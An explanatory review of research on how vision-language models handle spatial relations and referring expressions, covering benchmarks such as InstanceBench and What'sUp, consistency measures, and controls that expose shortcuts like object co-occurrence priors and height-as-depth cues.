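A model can do better with a relational expression than with the noun alone without using the relation, because the expression also names a landmark. It could find the right napkin by looking for one close to a hot dog, without interpreting "wrapped around". This shortcut should work better for relations such as "near" and "on", where the target is right at the landmark, than for "to the left of", where a distractor on the other side may be just as close.

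The results by relation type partly fit that prediction. Grounding DINO scored 83.0 percent on topological relations ("in", "on", "between"), 80.7 percent on proximity ("near", "by") and 69.1 percent on projective relations ("to the left of", "behind", "above"). LLaVA and DeepSeek-VL2 scored in the same order, but Qwen2.5-VL scored between 70.5 and 72.9 percent on all three. MGA-Net, which receives the relative positions of the boxes as input, did slightly better on projective relations than on proximity.

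The smaller categories have too few expressions to support conclusions. There are 2,361 expressions with one projective relation but only 14 with one adjacency relation ("against", "attached"), so one expression changes the adjacency score by about seven points. DeepSeek-VL2's best category is adjacency, where it scored 71.4 percent by getting ten of the 14 boxes correct.

Some of the errors Tumu and colleagues picked out resemble the confusion of target and landmark described in the previous section. When asked for the large branch to the right of a log that was behind a bear, four models boxed the log and Grounding DINO boxed the bear. In another picture, the target was a baseball player to the left of a helmet and to the right of home plate. Four models chose a player who was to the left of the helmet but not to the right of home plate, and DeepSeek-VL2 returned nothing.

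### One object, several descriptions

The remedy is to keep the object the same and change its description. *Unveiling the Mist over 3D Vision-Language Understanding* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) did this with 837 objects in scanned 3D rooms. People wrote three descriptions of each object, and a model got credit for an object only if it found it from all three. The best model, PQ3D, was correct on 76.1 percent of single descriptions but got credit for only 57.2 percent of objects. The first figure includes simplified, easier descriptions, which somewhat exaggerates the gap. The three descriptions also mix features and relations, so a failure can't be traced to one kind of description.

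InstanceBench, Li and colleagues' benchmark, controls both the object and the kind of description. Each test item has a photograph, one target and two main expressions that identify it, such as "the second person from the left" and "the person beside the bicycle". The models must return a mask of the target. Every photograph contains at least four objects of the target's category, so the noun alone is never enough to identify it. The test set covers 2,918 targets in 2,000 photographs.

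Li and colleagues sort expressions by what a listener has to work out, and accept an expression only if the listener needs that step to find the target, which rules out unnecessary landmarks. They also remove other features that would identify the target on their own. For example, if the only woman in a group is also the only person in red, an expression meant to test colour has to be "the person in red", because the noun in "the woman in red" would identify her without the colour.

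OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proposed which kinds of description would work for each target and drafted two of them. Two people then checked every item in turn, and about 40 percent of the final expressions are human replacements or additions. In a separate audit of 300 expressions, two annotators who had not seen the pictures before chose the intended target for 95.3 and 98.3 percent of the expressions and judged the intended step necessary for 97.0 and 99.3 percent.

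The rule still allows one shortcut. "The bottle to the left of the red cup" passes if the cup is needed to single out the bottle, even if there is no bottle to the cup's right. In that case, a model that picks the bottle nearest to the cup will succeed without using "left".

### Scores by kind of expression

The table shows the mean IoU between predicted and true masks for the three best mask-producing models among the 22 model versions Li and colleagues tested. "Landmark" replaces their term "anchor".

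| What identifies the target | Example | Expressions | SAMTok | X2SAM | UniPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own features, pose or action | "the bird with its wings spread" | 1,273 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| An extreme in its category | "the leftmost visible person" | 401 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| A comparison within its category | "the larger of the two pizza slices" | 113 | 69.2 | 74.1 | 64.7 |
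| A relation to one landmark | "the bottle to the left of the red cup" | 1,830 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| A place within a subgroup | "the middle chair among the three chairs around the small table" | 321 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 57.2 |
| Two landmarks together | "the dark suitcase between the wooden crate and the tan suitcase" | 635 | 60.3 | 58.7 | 57.1 |
| A rank in its category | "the second wine bottle from the left" | 403 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 45.6 |
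| Exclusion | "the person not wearing a hat" | 653 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 51.8 |
| A landmark that itself needs a description | "the dog beside the woman holding an umbrella" | 207 | 52.1 | 47.8 | 46.7 |

The models score 11 to 13 points higher on direct expressions than on those with one landmark. All three do even worse on a phrase like "the second wine bottle from the left", which names no landmark. To follow it, a model has to find every bottle and put them in order, whereas for "the leftmost bottle" it only has to look at one end.

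The rows still describe different objects, so this comparison has the same weakness as CopsRef. The source of the photograph makes a bigger difference than the landmark does. SAMTok averaged 76.9 on photographs from COCO and 57.4 on those from OpenImages.

Li and colleagues therefore compared some kinds of expression on items from the same source and category, with targets of similar size, phrases of similar length and similar numbers of same-category objects. Four models still scored 10 to 26 points lower on ranks than on extremes. Expressions whose landmark needs its own description scored 7 to 13 points lower than those with one simple landmark, although for UniPixel the difference could be chance. Adding a second landmark led to a smaller drop of 2 to 3 points, which could also be chance. They made no matched comparison between direct expressions and expressions with one landmark, so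 it is unclear how much of that 11-to-13-point lead would remain after matching.

The test of exclusion used 589 pairs of expressions, each pair describing the same object in the same picture. The expression with "not" scored 9 to 23 points lower than the object's main expression, depending on the model, and only the description can explain the difference.

### A new wording and a new route

To measure whether a model keeps choosing the same object, Li and colleagues needed to know which object a mask was meant for, even if its outline was poor. They scored each object of the target's category by dividing the area it shares with the mask by the square root of the product of the object's area and the mask's area. They assigned the mask to the highest-scoring object if its score was at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 above the runner-up's. Otherwise, they treated the choice as unresolved and counted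 it as wrong.

The next test used 988 targets, each with three expressions: a main one, a rewording that uses the same evidence, and one that takes a different route to the same object. It counted only cases in which the model had found the target from the main expression. Across eight models, the model found the target again in 94 to 98 percent of these cases when given the rewording, but in only 79 to 89 percent when given the expression that took a different route.

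So different wording is not the main difficulty. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* likewise reports that general models without extra training for the task were fairly stable when researchers rephrased an instruction. It also notes that a stable answer can be wrong, since a model may pick the same distractor every time. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only agreement on the correct object.

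The drop from one route to another has an innocent explanation, though. If the second expression is simply harder, a model will fail on it more often, whether or not its successes on the two are linked. The researchers corrected for this with a normalised consistency index:

index = (J − A × B) / (smaller of A and B − A × B)

A is the share of targets that the model finds from the main expression, B is the share it finds from the other expression, and J is the share it finds from both. J would equal A × B if the two successes were independent, and it can be at most the smaller of A and B. The index is 0 when J equals A × B and 1 when J reaches its maximum.

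Suppose a model finds 0.80 of the targets from the main expression, 0.70 from the other route and 0.60 from both. If the two results were independent, it would find 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 from both, and the maximum possible is 0.70. The index is therefore (0.60 − 0.56) / (0.70 − 0.56) = 0.04 / 0.14, or about 0.29. Of the targets the model found from the main expression, it also found 75 percent from the other route (0.60 / 0.80), which is only 5 points above the 70 percent expected if there were no link.

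| | Found again, reworded | Found again, new route | Index, reworded | Index, new route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMTok | 97.6% | 88.5% | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| UniPixel | 97.4% | 89.2% | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| ConverSeg | 96.1% | 87.2% | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| EVF-SAM2 | 94.3% | 78.5% | 0.58 | 0.06 |

The index was 0.32 to 0.53 lower for the new route in all eight models, and every confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The harder second expression therefore does not explain the whole effect.

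Both expressions refer to the same target in the same picture, so if models mostly failed on objects that are small, blurred or partly hidden, they would fail on both expressions and the index would be high. An index as low as 0.15 means that the failures depend more on the description than on the object.

That finding does not favour either of the main views. A model that relied on shortcuts would succeed when the shortcut for a particular phrase happened to work, so its success on one phrase would be largely unrelated to its success on another. A model that compared positions imprecisely would also make unrelated errors, because "beside the bicycle" and "second from the left" need different comparisons. The figures also pool every change of description, such as from relational to direct or from rank to exclusion, so they measure how much any change of evidence matters, not specifically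 a change from features to relations.

### Describing a different object

A test in which the target never changes can also miss a shortcut. In the earlier picture, with a laptop at 350 and mugs at 200, 500 and 800, "the rightmost mug" and "the second mug to the right of the laptop" both identify the mug at 800. A model that always chose the rightmost mug would pass this pair without reading either phrase.

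To rule out such models, Li and colleagues kept the picture but replaced the expression with one describing another object of the same category. The four models they tested moved their masks towards the newly described object in 90 to 94 percent of 1,370 cases. When they gave only the category name, mean IoU fell by 37 to 45 points. These results show that the models use the words that distinguish one object from another.

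The swapped items seem to have been easier than average. The four models' masks on the new objects reached a mean IoU of 77 to 81, compared with 57 to 67 on the whole test set. A model can also follow the new phrase by using any distinguishing word in it, including the name of a new landmark, so the test shows that models respond to descriptions but not that they apply the relation.

When models fail on expressions with landmarks, they usually mask the wrong object or no identifiable object. Loosening or tightening the thresholds for assigning a mask to an object barely changes the share of these failures. When a model finds the target from both the direct and the relational expression, its two masks have a mean IoU of 90 to 99 percent.

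The gap between routes, then, comes from how often models choose the right object. It shows that models use relations unreliably, but not that they can't use them. A model that couldn't use landmarks at all would have to guess, because every picture holds at least four candidates and the construction rule removes other features that would single one out. It would be right about a quarter of the time, or somewhat more often if it guessed the most conspicuous object. SAMTok's mean IoU on expressions with one landmark is 67.7. Since a mask on the wrong object adds almost nothing to that average, SAMTok must have found roughly two thirds of the targets or more.

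The model may have used the landmark but not the direction. Choosing the object nearest to the landmark would also beat guessing, and InstanceBench does not separately score the items where that strategy fails. Role reversal, described in the previous section, tests this more strictly.

### The same gap in general-purpose models

The models discussed so far were built or adapted to produce masks. Li and colleagues also tested general vision-language models in two ways. In one, the model drew a box and a separate program, SAM 3, turned it into a mask. In the other, the researchers drew a numbered box around every object of the target's category, and the model replied with a number.

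| Choosing a numbered box | Main expression | Other route | Average of the two | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.3% | 75.3% | 76.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.1% | 67.4% | 70.8% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.4% | 63.7% | 66.1% | 54.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash found the target from 76.3 percent of single expressions, and it got both expressions for the same target right 65.2 percent of the time. Some drop is unavoidable, since no model can get both right more often than it gets the harder one right. If its successes on the two expressions were independent, Gemini would have gotten both right 58.2 percent of the time. Calculating the consistency index from these published shares gives 0.41 for Gemini, 0.38 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.53 for Qwen3.8-27B.

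Those values are higher than the mask-producing models' 0.06 to 0.34, but the comparison is unfair to them. Their figures come only from COCO pictures, while the values above also cover the harder OpenImages pictures. Mixing easy and hard pictures makes successes coincide more often, which raises the index.

The open models did worse when they chose among numbered boxes than when they drew their own, although the numbered boxes were meant to make the task easier by leaving only the choice. Qwen3.8-27B found the target from both expressions in 69.8 percent of cases when it drew its own box and in 54.2 percent when it had to give a number. For the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 57.7 and 29.5 percent. Overlapping numbered boxes clutter the picture, and the model has to match the right number to the right object. The proprietary models took only the numbered version, so their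 scores may understate how well they would find the objects without numbered boxes.

Prompting did little to close the gap in the mask-producing models. Li and colleagues spelled out the kind of reasoning an expression needed, or told the model to consider the candidates first. Mean IoU changed by between −2.1 and +0.1 points. General models do better on Ref-Adv when they reason in text first, but a model built to output a mask may not be able to write out a comparison before it answers.

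### Training on matched expressions

If relational grounding is weak because training rarely requires it, training on better expressions should help. Li and colleagues tested this on LAVT and DETRIS, two smaller models built only for this task. They continued training each model for three passes over 930 COCO pictures, using either the original RefCOCO-style phrases, InstanceBench expressions, or half of each. The pictures, masks, number of examples and starting weights were the same in all three conditions, so only the wording of the expressions differed.

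| | Training expressions | Both masks good (IoU ≥ 0.7) | Correct object from every expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVT | original | 13.8% | 26.0% |
| LAVT | half and half | 18.7% | 32.3% |
| LAVT | InstanceBench | 20.8% | 33.5% |
| DETRIS | original | 29.5% | 37.7% |
| DETRIS | half and half | 32.1% | 42.0% |
| DETRIS | InstanceBench | 31.3% | 41.2% |

(Averages over three training runs.)

After training on InstanceBench expressions, LAVT identified the correct object from every expression 7.6 points more often, and DETRIS gained 4.3 points from the mixture. Only the text changed, so the original expressions must have contributed to the weakness. This agrees with the 25-point gain on Ref-Adv that Gao and colleagues achieved with ReferFlow without changing the model size.

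The gains are modest, however, and both models still fail on most targets. The training and test expressions also came from the same process, in which GPT-5.5 drafted them and a set of rules removed unnecessary features, so the models might have learned the style of these phrases along with the reasoning. Li and colleagues did not test the retrained models on another benchmark, and they describe the result as evidence from a short continuation of training, not as a general improvement in reasoning.

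### Boxes, coordinates and words in video

Another way to isolate the description is to replace it with something that needs no interpretation, such as a box drawn on the picture. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about short film clips. One set of 2,000 questions asks what one of two people in a clip is doing. The other person's action is always among the four options, so a model that recognises the actions but mixes up the people may choose it.

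Five models answered the same questions with the person identified in three ways. A coloured box followed the person through the clip, the prompt gave the coordinates of the person's box at the clip's midpoint, or the prompt described the person's position at the midpoint in words such as "leftmost person" or "second person from the left".

| | Drawn box | Coordinates | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.0% | 51.4% | 59.5% |
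| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7% | 57.1% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47.9% | 38.1% | 46.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.7% | 39.5% | 52.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.5% | 49.8% | 59.8% |

Every model did best with the drawn box and worst with coordinates. With words, the models scored 5.6 to 13.3 points higher than with coordinates, but 1.2 to 6.5 points lower than with the box. Faure and colleagues attribute the poor results with coordinates largely to the models' difficulty interpreting the numbers.

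The models answer better from "second person from the left" than from the exact position, which is some evidence that they can use a described order. The remaining shortfall is a rough estimate of how much worse they do because they have to work out who is meant. It is rough because the box follows the person throughout, whereas the words fit only the midpoint, and the person who is leftmost then may not be leftmost a second later. The phrases also name no landmark. They are extremes and ranks in InstanceBench's terms, so the result is little evidence about how the models handle phrases like "the person to the left of the piano".

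The disadvantage of identifying people by words instead of a drawn box seems to grow with the number of people. In a second set of questions, models had to identify two people and say how they were interacting. They scored 0.8 to 4.1 points lower with words than with drawn boxes in scenes with two people, and 8.1 to 13.1 points lower in scenes with four. Over the whole set, no method of identifying people without a drawn box was consistently better. Qwen3.5-27B did best with coordinates (79.6 percent, against 77.3 with boxes).

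A model can attach an action to the wrong person even when a box is drawn in the image. On the questions about what one person is doing, the strongest model in the table was wrong almost a third of the time with the box. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of them would be the other person's action. The share was higher in 13 of 16 models, including Qwen3.5-27B at 45 percent and VideoLLaMA3-7B at 53 percent, the highest. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* also reports many errors with a drawn box in still pictures with many similar objects. Some of the apparent trouble with relational expressions is therefore trouble keeping the properties of neighbouring objects separate, which would affect direct expressions too.

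## Whether answers follow the picture or the typical scene

Photographs mostly show objects where people usually put them, so a model asked where the mug is relative to the table can answer "on" without using the image and will usually be right. The tests in the previous section kept the photograph and changed the description, so a model could have passed some of them by relying on knowledge of typical scenes. Other researchers have changed the photograph, chosen photographs of unusual scenes, or removed the picture altogether.

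### Guessing from the object names

The co-occurrence shortcut is to answer with the most common relation between the two named objects:

answer = the relation r with the highest P(r | object A, object B)

P(r | A, B) is the share of pictures containing A and B in which A has relation r to B. It doesn't depend on the picture the question is about.

Suppose that in photographs showing a mug and a table, the mug is on the table 95 percent of the time and under it the other 5 percent. A model that always answers "on" scores 95 percent on these photographs, but 0 percent on the exceptions and 50 percent on a balanced set with as many mugs under tables as on them. In grounding, if one mug is on the table and another is under it, a model that relies on the usual arrangement will box the mug on the table even when the phrase is "the mug under the table".

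A model can make this mistake without ignoring the picture. If it combines its expectations with what it sees, the odds multiply:

final odds = odds from typical scenes × odds from the picture

In the example, typical scenes favour "on" by 19 to 1. If the picture is slightly unclear and fits "under" ten times better than "on", the final odds still favour "on" by 19 to 10, and the model gets the question wrong. Combining the picture with the typical odds in this way is the best strategy on typical photographs, where "on" is much more likely. A low score on unusual scenes can therefore come from a model that uses the picture but gives it too little weight.

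A simpler bias is the word prior, where a model favours one relation word whatever the objects are. For example, the language model Vicuna nearly always answered "left" or "above" in tests by Song, Paperno and Gatt.

### The same objects in every arrangement

To make the shortcut useless, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed the same objects in each arrangement. Their benchmark, What'sUp, has 820 photographs in 205 sets of four. In subset A, a household object is on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table, chair or armchair. In subset B, one object is in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another on a black tabletop. The researchers used a tripod and changed almost nothing between photographs except the objects' positions. They took their own pictures because a Google image search for a mug under or beside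 a table found no accurate ones.

For each photograph, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Kamath and colleagues scored models on single photographs, on pairs with opposite relations, and on whole sets of four. A model that always answers "on" for the mug and the table gets a quarter of the photographs right but no complete pair or set.

The paper that introduced What'sUp also includes two benchmarks made from existing photographs. COCO-spatial has 2,687 images from COCO, each with two opposite captions, such as "left of" and "right of". Each object in the caption appears only once in the image and covers at least 3 percent of it, so the model doesn't have to search for it. GQA-spatial applies similar rules to 1,451 images from GQA. Both benchmarks isolate the spatial relation, but they keep the typical arrangements that What'sUp removes.

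The researchers tested 18 models, most of which scored how well a caption fits an image. The table shows three of them and a version of CLIP that the researchers trained further on 300,000 examples, made partly from spatial captions for everyday photographs.

| | What'sUp | COCO-spatial | GQA-spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 47.4% | 46.9% |
| CLIP after the extra training | 26.7% | 63.9% | 59.5% |
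| XVLM-COCO (best average) | 42.1% | 71.0% | 68.1% |
| BLIP-VQA (best on What'sUp) | 47.8% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| People (100 items per benchmark) | 100% | 97.3% | 99.0% |

Training on everyday photographs raised CLIP's scores on the two everyday benchmarks by an average of 14.6 points but lowered its What'sUp score by 4.3. This would happen if the model had learned which arrangements are usual. Kamath and colleagues mention What'sUp's unusual placements and the different style of its photographs as possible causes of the drop.

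A model that guesses at random also scores 25 percent, so the low scores of 2023 don't show that the models relied on typical scenes. Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for every input, while others seemed to choose at random. Correcting each caption's score for how well it fits images in general hardly improved What'sUp scores, so the researchers concluded that a preference for common captions could not fully explain the failures.

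CLIP apparently never learned the relations well. Common spatial prepositions appear in only about 0.2 percent of the captions in LAION-2B, a large web collection used to train versions of CLIP. When researchers added captions with the preposition reversed as wrong answers during training, CLIP learned to narrow the choice to the true caption and its reversed copy but could not learn to tell those two apart.

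Newer models do far better on What'sUp. Cui, Yang and colleagues tested four of them in 2026 on subset A, with all four options.

| | Left and right | On and under |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.0% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.0% | not tested |

These models cannot be answering from the object names, because that would get only a quarter of the items right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may still do so to a small extent. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 99 percent on left and right when it chose between only the two opposite relations. Many of its wrong answers with four options were therefore probably "on" or "under", and household objects pictured with a table are usually on it.

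What'sUp doesn't remove every shortcut. The table stays in place while the mug moves, so a mug to the left of the table is also further left in the picture than one to the right of it. A model can therefore choose between "left" and "right" from the mug's position in the picture alone.

### One caption for two photographs

*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2023) uses pairs of existing photographs from COCO. An annotator saw two photographs containing the same two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and completed "The cat is ___ the laptop" with a relation from a fixed list, so that the sentence was true of one photograph and false of the other. A model that uses only the sentence would get one of the two right. At least three other people checked each item. The dataset has 10,972 items and 66 relations, from "under" to "facing away from".

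People scored 95.4 percent on a sample of 500 items. Four models of the time, including CLIP, struggled to reach 70 percent even after training on the dataset.

A second version of the dataset tests for memorised object pairs by splitting the object names between training and test. If "dog" appears in training, no test item mentions a dog, so a model can't use what it learned in training about where dogs usually are. The models did very poorly on this version, which suggests that their performance depended heavily on familiar objects. The result doesn't show how much of that dependence came from knowing typical arrangements and how much from recognising the objects.

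Some wrong answers in this dataset could also come from a difference in viewpoint. In one photograph, a potted plant is to the left of a bench from the viewer's position but to the right from the bench's own orientation. Liu and colleagues told annotators to accept a sentence if it was true from either viewpoint. A model that consistently uses the viewer's left and right will therefore lose points on some items even if it identifies the layout correctly.

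### Leaving out the picture

A text-only baseline is the score of a language model that receives the question without the picture. If the score is above chance, some answers can be guessed from the wording alone. According to Kamath and colleagues, GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, scored 27 points above chance on the spatial questions in *VALSE*. The no-expression test does the reverse, giving the model the picture without the phrase.

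*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) compared models with and without images on PaintSkills, a set of artificial images in which each arrangement is equally common. The models had to say whether one object was above, below, left of or right of another. Vicuna, the language model in LLaVA-1.5, scored 25.6 percent without the images, almost exactly chance. LLaVA-1.5 scored 63.0 percent with them. About 37 points came from the images, so a strong language prior cannot explain LLaVA's score on this test.

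That result is weaker evidence about photographs, because PaintSkills was designed to make guessing useless. It also doesn't rule out that such guesses caused some of LLaVA's errors. A model might answer "on" too often even when doing so doesn't raise its score, and a text-only baseline can't detect this. To find out whether a particular model's answers depend on the picture, researchers have to test that model without it.

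Liao and colleagues did so by replacing each picture with a plain grey one of the same size. They used 1,047 questions from ViewSpatial-Bench about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, each with two opposite answers to choose from. They also trained linear probes to read the right answer from the model's internal vectors. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All scores except the probe's are balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on the two possible answers, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent.

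| | Probe | Real picture | Grey picture | Picture from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

The probe recovers all three kinds of relation well, but the model's answers depend on the picture in different ways. Its left-right answers fall to chance without the correct picture, so they depend on it. Its above-below answers are equally accurate with any picture. Its front-behind answers are well below chance with the correct picture and close to chance without it, so the model uses information from the picture, but in a way that leads to wrong answers.

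Liao and colleagues strengthened the direction for "above" and "below" in the model's internal vectors, and its accuracy (before balancing) rose from 59 to 79 percent. But the same change raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey picture, almost as much as the 21 points with the real one, so the gain is weak evidence that the model had seen the layout without making full use of it. The steering experiments on COCO-spatial described earlier used random directions as a control, which would not have revealed this problem.

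Liao and colleagues attribute the above-below answers to a habit of defaulting to "above", but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that always said "above" would have a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, and this model's was 70 percent. It got about 99 percent of the "above" items right and 40 percent of the "below" items. It said "below" almost only when that was correct, and because the picture was grey, it could only have known this from the names of the objects. So the model was also using the object-pair prior, for example that lamps are usually above tables.

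If the names are enough to answer a question, a model will do equally well with the real picture and a grey one, even if it can use the picture. Liao and colleagues classify above-below answers as independent of the picture in every capable model they tested, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 94.6 percent on those questions. If that score doesn't depend on the picture, the wording must be enough to answer nearly all the questions.

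Their results on What'sUp support this interpretation. When the same objects appear both on and under the table, their names don't indicate the answer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5 percent with the right picture and 47.6 percent with the wrong one. The model can evidently use a picture to tell whether an object is on or under a table, but many of the ViewSpatial questions didn't require this. The model scored about 56 percent on questions about the height of objects in a third benchmark, 3DSRBench, with or without the picture, which suggests that it could neither get the answer from the picture nor infer it without one.

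The reversed front-behind answers also depend on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5 percent on "in front of" and "behind" in What'sUp and 72.8 percent on questions about which object was closer to the camera in 3DSRBench. Both scores fell to about 49 percent when the model was given the wrong picture. Liao and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a different convention for "front" and "back" from the one ViewSpatial-Bench uses. But changing the words to "closer" and "farther" did not bring the model above chance on a set of 153 questions, so the wording isn't the only cause.

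The reversal occurred in most of the 14 models tested and often grew with model size. InternVL3 scored 38 percent with 2 billion parameters, 31 percent with 8 billion and 28 percent with 14 billion. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the depth signal inside the model by about half a turn raised accuracy from 21 to 77 percent. The model therefore encoded depth but used it in reverse.

Cui, Yang and colleagues also found that above-below answers depend less on position than left-right answers do. They counted an answer as following position if it changed when they mirrored the vision encoder's position numbers along the relevant axis. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B, 77 to 89 percent of left-right answers on CV-Bench followed position, compared with 38 to 43 percent of above-below answers. Some of the remaining above-below answers still depended on the picture, since they changed when the researchers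 turned the photograph upside down.

Turning the What'sUp photographs upside down left 28 to 50 percent of the "on" and "under" answers unchanged, while mirroring them horizontally left at most 4 percent of the left-right answers unchanged. A model that still says "on" for an upside-down photograph may be relying on the usual arrangement, but its answer may also be correct, because a mug resting on a table still rests on it when the photograph is upside down. "On" and "under" are therefore poor words for testing whether a model reads vertical position.

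### Higher in the picture, farther away

Some shortcuts use the picture but not the relation in the question. In most photographs, an object that is farther from the camera is also higher in the picture. For a level camera at height h above a flat floor, a point on the floor at distance Z appears

f × h / Z

below the horizon, where f is the focal length in pixels. With a camera 1.5 metres high and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 2 metres away touches the floor 750 pixels below the horizon, and an object 5 metres away touches it 300 pixels below. A model can therefore treat "higher" as "farther" and usually be right. But if a mug sits on a high shelf near the camera and the laptop is on a desk farther back, the rule wrongly makes the mug the one "behind the laptop".

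Min and colleagues divided the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether the farther object appears higher in the image. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it was higher in 80.9 percent of questions and lower in 10.7 percent. In the rest, the objects' vertical positions differed by less than 5 percent of the image. In the 3D part of CV-Bench, the farther object was higher in 60.5 percent of questions and lower in 10.8 percent. Excluding near ties, always choosing the higher object as the farther one would answer about 85 percent of the CV-Bench questions correctly, so a model can score well without estimating depth.

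Photographs contain clues to depth other than height, such as size and overlap. SpatialTunnel isolates height by using computer-generated corridors with symmetrical floors, walls and ceilings. Farther objects appear higher in the picture when they are on the floor, but lower when they are on the ceiling. Each scene has two objects at fixed distances from the camera. Each object is placed at 16 positions around the corridor's cross-section, which gives 256 arrangements in which the objects' heights change but their order in depth does not. The model answers questions such as whether the first object is closer to the camera than the second.

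The table shows how models did when the farther object was higher and when it was lower. EmbSpatial-Bench figures are accuracy, and SpatialTunnel figures are the average probability the model gave to the right answer. Rows marked "2M" show the same models after further training on 2 million examples from five spatial datasets.

| | EmbSpatial, farther object higher | EmbSpatial, farther object lower | SpatialTunnel, farther object higher | SpatialTunnel, farther object lower |
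|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7% | 32.6% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2M | 60.9% | 24.0% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0% | 27.1% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2M | 60.7% | 41.1% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Molmo-7B | 63.5% | 34.9% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Molmo-7B, 2M | 65.3% | 39.5% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3% | 41.7% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Every model did better when the farther object was higher. The SpatialTunnel scores also indicate how much a model relies on cues other than height. If a model judged depth only by height, the probability it gave to the right answer when the farther object was higher would go to the wrong answer when that object was lower, so the two scores would add up to about 1. The scores add up to exactly 1.00 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B after the extra training, so it had no usable sense of depth in these scenes. They add up to 1.83 for Qwen3-VL-235B, so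 height has only a small effect on its answers.

Min and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with more training data even while benchmark scores rise. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's overall score on EmbSpatial-Bench rose from 62.3 to 65.7 percent with 2 million examples, while the gap between the two kinds of question widened from 22 to 37 points.

The other two models don't fit it as well. NVILA's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew from 22 to 42 points with 80,000 examples but shrank to 20 points with 2 million, and on CV-Bench it shrank from 34 to 3. Molmo's gap on EmbSpatial-Bench grew from 29 to 36 points with 400,000 examples and then shrank to 26. A moderate amount of spatial training often strengthened the shortcut, apparently because the training photographs had the same regularity. Much more training weakened it again in two of the three models.

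The differences between models also show in their internal vectors. Min and colleagues asked each question twice, swapping the order of the objects, and subtracted one final vector from the other. If a model has a consistent code for distance, these difference vectors should point the same way for different pictures. Models with more consistent difference vectors on SpatialTunnel did better on the EmbSpatial-Bench and CV-Bench questions where the farther object was lower in the picture, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. The correlations cover only a few families of models and don't prove that the code causes the better answers.

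Cui, Yang and colleagues questioned whether the models rely too much on height. On the depth questions in CV-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the higher object as the farther one in 84.9 percent of cases, which is exactly how often the higher object was farther. Because the two rates are equal, its mistakes must have been split evenly between choosing the higher object when the lower one was farther and choosing the lower object when the higher one was farther. This is compatible with Min and colleagues' results, because a model can choose the higher object at the right overall rate but in the wrong pictures.

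Their experiments also traced the height cue to the vision encoder. When they mirrored the encoder's row numbers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed 51.0 percent of the answers that had agreed with the height rule but only 17.2 percent of those that had gone against it. Shuffling the rows at random produced a weaker version of the same pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the cue depends on the row numbers, but it does not establish that the model derives "far" directly from them. The pattern did not recur on EmbSpatial-Bench.

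### Familiar sizes

Models can also answer as if objects have their usual size. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Indoor to Open World*, photographed a miniature bed at one third of normal scale and asked Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro how long it was. The model described it as a double bed and estimated 1.9 metres, which was reasonable because nothing in the photograph showed the scale. The estimate was still 1.9 metres after the researchers added a real cat to the scene, which made the scale obvious.

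To go beyond a single example, the researchers made two sets of artificial rooms with the same layouts, one with normal furniture and one with the object sizes changed. Gemini's score for estimating size, which gives partial credit for answers near the true value, fell from 54.7 to 28.3 in the abnormal rooms, while people's scores dropped only slightly. Gemini's distance estimates also got worse, though by less, which suggests that it based them on assumed sizes. A model that does this could misjudge "the mug behind the laptop" if the mug were unusually small, because a small mug nearby looks like a normal one farther away.

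Wu and colleagues also removed the pictures from OpenBench, their set of 8,736 questions about outdoor video. The video raised models' scores by 2.2 to 12.4 points and people's by 22.6. The researchers interpret the models' small gains as reliance on language. Inability to do the task explains them at least as well, since GPT-5, which averaged 29.7, may have learned little from the video. The abnormal rooms are better evidence of reliance on language, because the model's scores fell when the sizes stopped being typical.

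### Which control rules out which shortcut

Testing a model with a grey picture shows whether it relies on the word prior or the object-pair prior, since both work without a picture. It cannot show whether the model uses the picture but answers from the target's position in the frame, its height or its distance to the landmark. Detecting those shortcuts requires pictures in which they give the wrong answer.

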